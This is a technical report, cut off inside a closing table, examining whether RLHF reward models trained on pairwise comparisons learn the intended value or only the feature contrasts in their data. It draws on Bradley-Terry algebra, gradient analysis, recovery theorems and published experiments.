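# Do reward models trained on pairwise comparisons represent the target value or only the contrasts in their data?

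## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what is in dispute

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. It is usually a language model that outputs a single number. AI developers use reward models to pick the best of several responses, to filter training data, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. The target value is the property the developer wants the score to measure, such as helpfulness or correctness. Nobody can write this property down as a formula, so developers collect comparisons, in which a person or another AI system marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The reward model then learns to reproduce those choices. It is an open question whether the model encodes what makes a response good or only whatever happened to separate the responses in its pairs.

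### From a comparison to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual pipeline into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask labellers which response in each pair they prefer, and fit a reward model to the labels. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

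*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings for some 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so nine responses give 36. Comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They had to process all the comparisons for a prompt together instead. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a second labeller would have reversed the label in more than a quarter of cases. This is one reason to distinguish the labels from the target value.

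A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, called its base model. At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next piece of text. To make a reward model, developers replace that last layer with a much smaller one. In the default design that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the new layer is the scalar head, a linear layer with one output that reads the hidden state at the final position of the response. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in that hidden state, and a property of the response can affect the score only if it affects those numbers.

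What remains is to connect scores to choices, and for this almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score and simplify, the probability of preferring response y to response y′ for prompt x becomes

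P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the training loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and training lowers the average of this quantity over the dataset.

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected response scores 1, the margin is 1, and the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the margin would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is one minus the probability of the observed choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. At a margin of 3 it drops to 0.05. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a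 wide margin therefore hardly change it, whatever the reason it orders them correctly.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences. He warns that the Bradley–Terry model is a convenient likelihood that does not require human values to be a single number, and that real labels also reflect fatigue, instructions, expertise and disagreement.

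In the last phase, the policy is trained to maximise its expected score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues say that one reason for the penalty is to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, which implies that the score is reliable only over some range.

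### What the loss leaves free

Suppose we add to every score a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The margin becomes [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)], and c(x) cancels. Scores of 102 and 101 therefore give the same preference probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1. This holds for every pair and every choice of c, so the shifted and unshifted scores have the same training loss, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish them.

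Shifting the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount does no harm in the standard uses. It doesn't change how those responses are ranked, which of n responses is best, or the ideal policy under the penalised objective. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r(x, y)/β). The shift multiplies all these weights for a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

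The comparison loss does not fix absolute scores or make scores comparable between prompts. If a poem scores 3 and an answer about tax law scores 1, the loss gives no reason to think the poem is better. Developers who need a common zero have to impose one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine the scores of several reward models. A median across models with different offsets is meaningless, so they added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

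In the reward models that *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined, the offsets carried information about which prompts had good responses, even though the pairwise loss does not depend on them. The paper pooled the responses to 378 prompts, four per prompt, all with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% with the highest reward model scores. It then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. After the subtraction, the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six of the main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and for the three trained on pairs it fell by 0.15 to 0.33. A plausible explanation is that a network scores all prompts with the same weights and inherits much of its structure from the base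 model, which restricts c(x) even where the loss does not. However, the experiment does not establish where the information came from.

The prompt-only shift is a narrow ambiguity that is easily confused with a wider one. If the two responses in every training pair are equally polite, the reward model's weight on politeness cancels out of every margin, much as c(x) does. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the same algebra for a policy, where changing the weight on a feature leaves the ratio of two responses' probabilities unchanged if both have the same value of that feature. Unlike c(x), however, politeness is a property of the response, so a new pair may well differ in it. The weight then affects the margin, even though the training pairs did nothing directly to set it. Most of the dispute is about this wider kind of ambiguity.

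### What "represent the target value" can mean

Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question. The chosen answer is cautious and mentions uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the labeller cared about caution or brevity. A reward model could order this pair correctly because its score falls when the caveat is missing or because it rises with length. Whether either kind of model represents the target value depends on which of three things we mean by that phrase.

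Representing the target value may mean *correct ordering*, where the better response gets the higher score wherever the model is used. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model needs only this, since any increasing transformation of the true reward ranks responses in the same way. The usual measure is accuracy, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define as the share of pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy in this sense depends on the distribution of pairs, which is easy to forget when a benchmark reports one number. The length-based model, for example, is accurate as long as the better answers are also the longer ones.

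Representing the target value may mean *internal tracking*, in which some feature inside the network varies with the target value and the score depends on that feature. Researchers look for such features with probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations. A model that scores responses by length fails this test even where it orders them perfectly. A reward model might also contain a good feature for medical correctness, left over from pretraining, but have a scalar head that gives it almost no weight. A probe would then detect the feature, but the score would still get pairs wrong.

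*R-Align* (2026) offers indirect evidence that a reward model's reasons for a correct verdict affect the policies trained against it. It studies generative reward models, which write out a rationale along with their verdict. On three benchmarks, the accuracy of the verdicts correlated only weakly, at 0.22 to 0.38, with the performance of the trained policies. A stricter measure that also checks the rationale correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The evidence is indirect because a written rationale is not an internal feature and may be a poor guide to one.

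Representing the target value may also mean *robustness under optimisation*, where the score stays correct when a policy is trained to raise it. This is a stricter requirement than ordering a fixed set of responses correctly, because training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, including those scored highly by mistake. A policy trained against the length-based model would learn to write long responses, with or without a caveat.

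Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a policy slowly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The gradient of the expected reward is then close to zero. They prove a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times as large. In a simplified setting, they also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. I would not count this as a failure to represent the value, since every ranking is right, but it means that a disappointing policy is weak evidence that the reward model's scores are wrong.

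### Three answers

Published arguments and results suggest three answers to the question of what a reward model learns. This report draws the answers from the works named below, but states them more bluntly than those works do.

According to the *contrast answer*, a reward model learns the features that differ between the chosen and rejected responses in its pairs, whether or not those features belong to the target value. A derivation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives this answer some support. It shows that when the rest of the network is frozen, each pair moves the scalar head along the difference between the two hidden states, so whatever the responses have in common cancels out.

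The *recovery answer* is that enough comparisons of the right kind determine the scores themselves, up to the harmless shift, so a reward model can learn the value from differences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that under certain conditions the model that minimises the loss reproduces the true preference probabilities for the pairs compared in the data.

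The *pretraining answer* is that the comparisons leave much of what a reward model values undetermined, and the base model determines the rest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models trained on the same preference data still differed by base model. Those built on Llama favoured words of agency, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words of communion, such as "love".

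### Why accuracy on held-out pairs does not decide between them

The obvious test, counting how often the reward model scores the chosen response higher on held-out pairs, cannot distinguish between the three answers, because the model should do well under all of them. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and contain the same contrasts, so a model that learned only those contrasts would pass, and so would a model that learned the value.

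Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models can score about equally well on this test and still prefer different responses. They pretrained the same language model, T5, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time, both on summaries and on a dialogue task, at every size. Training a policy against one of the models widened the disagreement. The comparisons used for fine-tuning had therefore not determined how the models would rank new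 responses.

Changing the labellers is a somewhat harder test. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of labellers outside it with 69.6%. This is good evidence that the models had not merely memorised individual tastes, but because the kind of response stayed the same, it is no evidence about how they would judge new kinds.

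Accuracy also predicts the performance of the resulting policies less well than one would hope. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between the two, with reward models of similar accuracy leading to different policies. How well accuracy predicts performance depends heavily on the choice of test pairs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes policies trained from one starting model against 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing benchmark, M-RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on CARE, the study's own benchmark for cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

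To tell these answers apart, researchers therefore need pairs or models that differ from the training set-up in a chosen way. If the contrast answer is right, a reward model should fail where a familiar contrast is missing or points to the worse response, and changing the contrasts in the training pairs should change what it scores highly. If the recovery answer is right, reward models with different starting points should converge as their comparisons become more varied and better linked. If the base model determines the scores that the comparisons leave open, replacing it while keeping the data fixed should change scores most for the responses that the comparisons constrain least.

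## The view that reward models learn only the differences within their pairs

The argument that reward models learn only the differences within their pairs starts from the training loss. It is easiest to follow for the simplest reward model, a scalar head on a frozen language model.

### A feature that never differs gets no gradient

Write φ(x, y) for the list of numbers that describes response y to prompt x, such as its final hidden state, and w for the weights of the head, so that the score is the weighted sum w·φ(x, y). Let Δ = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) be the difference between the chosen and the rejected response. The margin is then w·Δ, the loss is −log σ(w·Δ), and its gradient with respect to the weights is

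gradient = −σ(−w·Δ) Δ.

Δ determines the direction of the update, and the positive factor σ(−w·Δ) affects only its size. If a feature has the same value in both responses, its entries in Δ and the gradient are zero. If this holds for every pair in the dataset, training never changes the weight on that feature.

Gradient descent that starts from zero therefore produces a sum of the training differences, each multiplied by a positive number. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows that if some set of weights orders every training pair correctly, the head converges in direction to the max-margin separator, the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. This definition depends only on the differences, so two datasets with the same differences would lead to the same ranking even if they had no response in common.

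Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a statistical counterpart. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they bound the distance between the estimated and true weights. With n comparisons and d features, this error shrinks roughly as √(d/n). However, they measure it using a matrix Σ, the average of ΔΔᵀ over the pairs. An error in a direction in which no pair differs has length zero under Σ, so the bound holds however large that error is. In their example, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). These differ only in the second feature, so even a million comparisons between them would give no information about the first weight.

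Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which picking the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, for any number of comparisons n above one. On the same problem, the loss of a pessimistic rule, which lowers the scores of responses that the comparisons cover poorly, shrinks as 1/√n. The comparisons therefore contain enough information to choose well, but only if the choice accounts for which scores are unreliable.

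### A worked example

Suppose three features describe a response: correctness, length and safety. In every training pair, the chosen response is one unit more correct and one unit longer than the rejected one, and equally safe, so the difference between them is Δ = (1, 1, 0). All weights start at zero. The first margin is therefore 0, and since σ(0) = 0.5, the first step raises the weights on correctness and length by half the learning rate each and leaves the safety weight unchanged. Later steps are smaller but change the weights in the same proportions. If training stops when the weights are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, the margin on every training pair is 3, and the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.95.

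If a correct answer is three units shorter than a wrong one, the difference is (1, −3, 0) and the margin is 1.5 − 4.5 = −3, so the model assigns a probability of 0.05 that a labeller prefers the correct answer. Longer training makes this error larger. When both weights reach 3, the margin is −6 and the probability is 0.002. Two responses that differ only in safety get a margin of 0 and a probability of 0.5, even if one is dangerous.

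Many other weights fit the training pairs equally well. Any two weights on correctness and length that add up to 3 give the same loss, and the weight on safety could be any number. Weights of 3 and 0 would score correctness and ignore length, while weights of 0 and 3 would do the opposite. Gradient descent starting from zero splits the weight evenly because the two features always change together and by the same amount. How a network divides the weight between features that vary unequally is a separate problem.

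The example simplifies real training in three ways. First, it keeps the features fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* notes that training the whole network adds hard-to-interpret terms to the update that depend on the architecture. All parameters were trained in the paper's experiments, yet the results still closely matched its analysis with fixed features. Researchers also use fixed features in practice. Pukdee and colleagues, for instance, trained linear heads on frozen embeddings from a Llama model to compare four preference datasets.

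The example also sets the initial weight on safety to zero. If that weight had started at 0.4, training would have left it there, and the scores would depend on safety even though no comparison had set the weight.

The most consequential simplification is giving each feature its own coordinate. In a language model's hidden state, features are closer to directions, which can overlap. Suppose the safety direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the correctness direction, and the length direction is at right angles to both. Training on the same pairs gives a weight vector of 1.5 times the sum of the correctness and length directions. One extra unit of safety now raises the score by 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the model favours the safer of two otherwise equal responses with probability 0.61. With a cosine of −0.3, it would favour the less safe one.

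The strict version of this view, that a feature cannot affect the score if it never varies within a pair, is therefore false for any model with overlapping features. A weaker version still holds, in which such a feature gets no training signal of its own and affects the score only through the starting weights or through its similarity, inside the network, to features that did vary.

### How sampling fixes what a dataset can measure

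The differences in a dataset depend on how its developers produce the responses. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe three steps in making a preference dataset: someone writes a prompt, one or more models generate responses to it, and a labeller chooses between them. They call the features that vary within the pairs the dataset's measurable preferences, and the features that predict the labeller's choice its expressed preferences. The first two steps determine the measurable preferences. If the two responses in every pair are both secular or both traditional, the dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values, even if the labellers have a strong one.

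Developers commonly sample the responses independently, so two responses rarely differ in a property that few responses have. If 4% of responses have the property, two responses differ in it about 8% of the time (2 × 0.04 × 0.96), and a set of four includes at least one response with it about 15% of the time.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues found similarly low coverage for ordinary chatbot prompts. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to express different values, and had 21 language models answer the same prompts. People's choices spread widely along two dimensions that social scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The models' English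 answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Averaged across models, a set of four independently generated responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, had no consistent effect on coverage. Asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

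The team then tested whether the choice of responses limits what a model can learn. They kept the prompts fixed, generated the responses in three ways, and had GPT-4o label each set for a chosen value. One of their training methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the pairwise loss to a language model's own probabilities instead of to a separate score. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO towards traditional values beat its original version in 49% of comparisons when the responses were independent samples from one model, 56% when they were independent samples from 21 models, and 81% when the team asked for diverse responses. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results in all three conditions, so its errors cannot easily explain the gap. The experiment trained policies, so extending the result to separate reward models is an inference,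 though a small one because both use the same loss.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, isolated the difference within a pair even more cleanly. They used DPO to train a Llama model on pairs whose responses contained known numbers of bold section headings. The model wrote 5.9 headings per response before training. After training to prefer three headings over two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. It wrote 1.1 when the preference was reversed and 6.1, almost the same as before training, when both responses had three headings. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three-heading responses alone lowered the number to 4.4.

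The model had thus learned that labellers preferred more headings, but nothing about how many they wanted. A labeller who thinks three headings are ideal and one who wants as many as possible would both prefer three to two, so the pairs fit both preferences equally well. Training produced a model close to the more extreme preference.

### What preference datasets contain

Movva and colleagues developed a method for listing a dataset's contrasts without deciding in advance what to look for. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder with 32 features to reconstruct each difference from about four of them. The features are signed, so a positive value means the first response has more of something and a negative value means the second does.

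A language model reads five pairs with large values for a feature and writes a short description of what the feature represents, such as "uses emojis". Another model then applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if that model's judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

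The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, and then applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows some of the effects for five of them. LMArena is a public website where users vote between two anonymous models. Community Alignment is the dataset of about 233,000 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected with their diverse-response method.

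| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
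| Community Alignment | practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | slang and informal language | +7 | 10% |

These few features predict the labels considerably better than guessing. The researchers measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Averaged over the five datasets in the table, the sparse features reached 0.672, while a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.766. The researchers calculated that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This share varied widely, from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

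This is good evidence that a short list of contrasts describes much of what labellers express. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because two predictors can agree on most pairs while relying on different features. The remaining gap could reflect something missing from the list, and Movva and colleagues suggest that part of it may be correctness relative to the prompt. The analysis also excluded questions with correct answers, where the target value is easiest to distinguish from style.

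Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used a different method and also reduced preferences to a small set of factors. They had GPT-4o propose reasons for 18,319 choices from an earlier LMArena dataset. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. The most common categories were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, and accuracy figured in 29% of the comparisons. The reasons are a language model's guesses, although 50 human raters who judged a sample chose "other reasons" only about 8% of the time. The contrasts within pairs can be substantive, since accuracy is part of the target value in most applications and the responses in many of these pairs apparently differed in it.

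PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the sampling of responses matters. Both projects told their annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models, and the features that Movva and colleagues found there mostly concern tone and whether the response engages with the topic. Community Alignment prompted a single model to give diverse responses, and the features found there concern content, such as whether an answer raises environmental issues or social justice. The comparison is not controlled, since the annotators wrote many of their own prompts and came from different countries. Still, a reward model trained on PRISM would have had little chance to learn which content people prefer, and one trained on Community Alignment would have had little chance to learn when people mind a refusal.

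The sustainability result shows that a contrast in the data can differ from the reason for a choice. Responses that stressed sustainability lost heavily, yet 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The annotators seem to have wanted relevance, and in these pairs the less relevant response was the one that mentioned sustainability. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might also penalise sustainability on prompts where it matters, but they did not test this.

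### Changing the labels on one contrast

The researchers tested a reward model on the refusal feature, which had the largest effect on LMArena. This feature is high for pairs in which one response refuses a toxic request and the other complies, often with unsafe content. Users mostly voted for the response that complied. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing yields 25%. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the rest of the benchmark changed by no more than the margin of error.

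A reward model that had learned nothing about safety would have scored around 25%. The original model scored far below that, so it had learned to favour unsafe responses. Reversing one contrast in a small part of the data largely undid this without disturbing the model's other judgements. Because the researchers changed only the labels, this is causal evidence that reward models learn the preferences expressed in their pairs.

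The experiment does not favour the contrast answer over the recovery answer, however. LMArena's users preferred compliance, so a reward model that perfectly recovered their preferences would also have failed the safety test. The mistake was to use their votes as a stand-in for the target value. The experiment also does not test features that never vary, because refusals varied in the pairs both before and after the swap.

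### Whether a network infers the general property

An obvious objection to the contrast answer is that a model can learn more from its pairs than the differences they contain. Someone who sees a thousand pairs in which the better answer is more accurate, clearer, or kinder may conclude that the score should measure overall quality, and then give an unsafe answer a low score without having seen one before. A network could do something similar if its hidden states contain a direction for overall quality that overlaps with the directions for all of these features, including safety. The overlap of 0.3 between safety and correctness in the worked example is a small case of the same mechanism.

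*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows that reward models can generalise beyond the wording of their training pairs. Its prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In training, the chosen response was always one of four that agreed, and the rejected response was one of four that disagreed. The researchers then tested the models on paraphrases that used different words. Reward models with a scalar head ordered every paraphrased pair correctly. Models that computed the score from the language model's probabilities, as DPO does, ordered only about 2% correctly, although they had also ordered every training pair correctly. The scalar-head models had therefore learned to score agreement rather than particular words. But the paraphrased pairs still differed in agreement, as the training pairs had, so the experiment leaves open whether anything transfers to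 a property that never varied in training.

Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, with no judge to check which answer was better. On a suite of 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data had relied on much stronger models. It apparently learned something as broad as competence from pairs of mediocre answers. But the two small models may also have differed in dozens of specific ways, each of which the 8-billion-parameter model learned separately.

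Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a feature. If "better answer" is a direction in the hidden states and every pair differs along it, then learning the difference is the same as learning the value. Learning contrasts is a problem only where the differences are narrower than the target value or mixed with something else. In the worked example, the developer can fix the problem by adding an equal number of pairs in which the correct answer is one unit shorter. The length terms then cancel, only the weight on correctness grows, and the model orders the difficult pair correctly. The gradient argument shows that a reward model depends on its pairs and features, but whether typical pairs and features are good enough has to be tested by experiment.

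A decisive experiment would train a reward model on pairs that differ in many aspects of quality but never in safety, then test it on pairs that differ only in safety. A reward model trained on the same pairs with shuffled labels would provide the baseline. If accuracy on safety exceeded the baseline and kept rising as the training pairs covered more aspects of quality, the network would be inferring something general. If accuracy stayed at the baseline, the view that reward models learn only the contrasts in their data would be right about safety. Repeating the test with several base models would show how much of any success came from pretraining. Such test pairs are hard to collect because, as Zhao notes, labels for very similar responses are noisy and expensive.

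An easier test uses pairs in which a property and a feature that usually accompanies it favour different answers. The Community Alignment dataset already provides a candidate. When a user asks how to cut a household's emissions, a reward model that had inferred relevance from that dataset should score the answer that discusses sustainability higher, while one that had learned only the contrast between answers with and without sustainability should still score it lower.

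## The view that comparisons can recover the value itself

Differences alone can be enough to recover a set of values. A surveyor who measures only the differences in height between neighbouring hills can work out every hill's height relative to the first, as long as a chain of measurements links them. According to the recovery answer, pairs of responses likewise determine the scores, apart from the harmless shift, if the pairs vary enough and link up. The gradient argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to features that never differ within a pair.

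### When one score can reproduce the preferences

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead of assuming that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a comparison drawn from the dataset has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. They define the conditional preference distribution as

ω(y preferred to y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)].

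The win rate of a response y against another response is the share of their comparisons that y wins. If labellers compare the two 100 times and choose y 80 times, the win rate is 0.8. This definition makes no assumption about why labellers chose as they did.

A score function can reproduce these shares exactly if and only if the ratio P(x, y, y′)/P(x, y′, y) equals h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. The score is then log h. Circular preferences violate this condition. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, then A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, which is impossible.

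One way of collecting data guarantees that a score exists. For each prompt, one source draws the chosen response from a distribution p₊(y|x), and another source independently draws the rejected response from p₋(y|x). The ratio above then becomes p₊(y|x) p₋(y′|x) / [p₊(y′|x) p₋(y|x)], which has the required form, and the score is the log density ratio

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)].

Suppose that good writers supply the chosen responses and bad writers the rejected ones, and that the two groups differ only in how often they cite sources, which is 60% of the time for good writers and 20% for bad ones. An answer with citations scores log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, and one without scores log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69. The margin is 1.79, so the answer with citations wins with probability σ(1.79) = 0.86. Counting pairs gives the same result. Only the chosen answer cites sources in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of pairs, and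 only the rejected answer does in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, so the answer with citations wins in 48/56 = 0.86 of the pairs where exactly one answer cites sources.

Proponents of both the recovery answer and the contrast answer can cite this theorem. The loss recovers the score exactly, as the recovery answer requires, but the score measures only how strongly a response's properties distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. If good writers also used bullet points 60% of the time and bad writers 20%, independently of citations, bullet points would raise the score by the same 1.79. If both groups gave dangerous advice equally often, it would have no effect on the score. The density ratio equals the target value only if the two sources differ in the target value and in nothing else.

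The theorem still gives a reason to think that a reward model can ignore some misleading features. Suppose good writers are correct more often than other writers, and correct answers tend to be longer. Suppose also that correct answers have the same distribution of lengths in both groups, and that the same is true of wrong answers. The length terms then cancel from p₊/p₋, and the score depends only on correctness. Length alone still predicts the label, but it adds nothing once the model accounts for correctness. This requires a network that can tell correct answers from wrong ones, and data with some short correct answers and some long wrong ones. It could not happen in the example where correctness and length always changed together.

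In most preference datasets, a labeller picks between two responses from the same model, so the chosen and rejected responses are not independent. Independence is sufficient but not necessary for a score to exist. Pukdee and colleagues show that whenever one score fits the preferences, some pair of independent sources would produce the same preferences. However, the density-ratio formula no longer applies to the raw frequencies. Suppose half of all responses cite sources, and labellers prefer the response with citations with probability 0.86 when only one has them. Then 68% of chosen responses and 32% of rejected ones cite sources. The formula would give a margin of 1.49, but fitting the Bradley–Terry model still recovers 1.79. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fit poorly when developers make the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

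### What training finds when no score fits

The training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, one for each pair of responses. Each divergence measures the gap between the true preference probability and the one the reward model predicts, and its weight is how often the pair appears in the data. If some available score function reproduces every preference probability, it minimises the loss. Otherwise, training finds the closest preferences that an available score function can express, which statisticians call a KL projection. Errors on rarely compared pairs add little to the loss, and pairs that are never compared add nothing.

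Pukdee and colleagues tested this with artificial preferences that no score function could reproduce. They knew the projection, which is the score function that comes closest to those preferences. As they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores' typical error relative to the projection fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. For preferences that a score function could reproduce, the probability error fell to 2.8 points with 131,072 comparisons. More data thus brings a reward model closer to the projection, and the remaining error comes from forcing the preferences into a single number.

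### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues show that a reward model's accuracy with finite data depends partly on the true margin, which is the difference in true reward between two responses. If the true margin is 3, an error of 1 in the estimated margin cannot reverse the order of the responses, but if it is 0.5, the same error can.

The other is connectivity, λ, which is based on a ratio that compares two score functions the reward model could represent. The numerator is the mean squared difference between their margins on the training pairs. The denominator is the variance of the difference between their scores on the responses that the model will later judge. λ is the smallest value of this ratio over all such pairs of functions. When λ is near zero, two reward models can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs and still disagree strongly on the responses they later judge.

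The simplest case is a fixed list of responses. If the data compare A with B and C with D but never compare across these groups, nothing fixes the score of A relative to C, and λ is zero. For a linear head, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2),

where Σ_P is the matrix of training differences that Zhu and colleagues used, and Σ_Q describes how the features vary among the responses in use. If a feature varies in use but never differs within a training pair, λ is zero. The central case of the contrast argument is therefore also a case in the recovery theory, the one in which its guarantee fails.

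The guarantee itself holds with high probability, for any threshold k above zero:

accuracy ≥ Pr(|true margin| ≥ k) − D·C/(k²λ).

Here D is a constant and C is a complexity term that is larger for more flexible models and normally shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The bound assumes that the reward model can represent the true score function. Halving λ doubles the second term, and when λ is zero the bound guarantees nothing, no matter how large the dataset is.

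The bound describes the worst case, so a particular target may be easier to learn than λ implies. In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues varied the distribution of rejected responses while keeping the true scores fixed. Connectivity and accuracy both fell when the rejected responses were almost always very bad or almost always very good. Low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high.

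They also measured connectivity on real data when they compared four preference datasets. They trained linear heads on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings, one for each dataset, using 10,000 pairs per head. They then tested all four heads on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Of the other three datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus more on safety, and SHP comes from Reddit posts.

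| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
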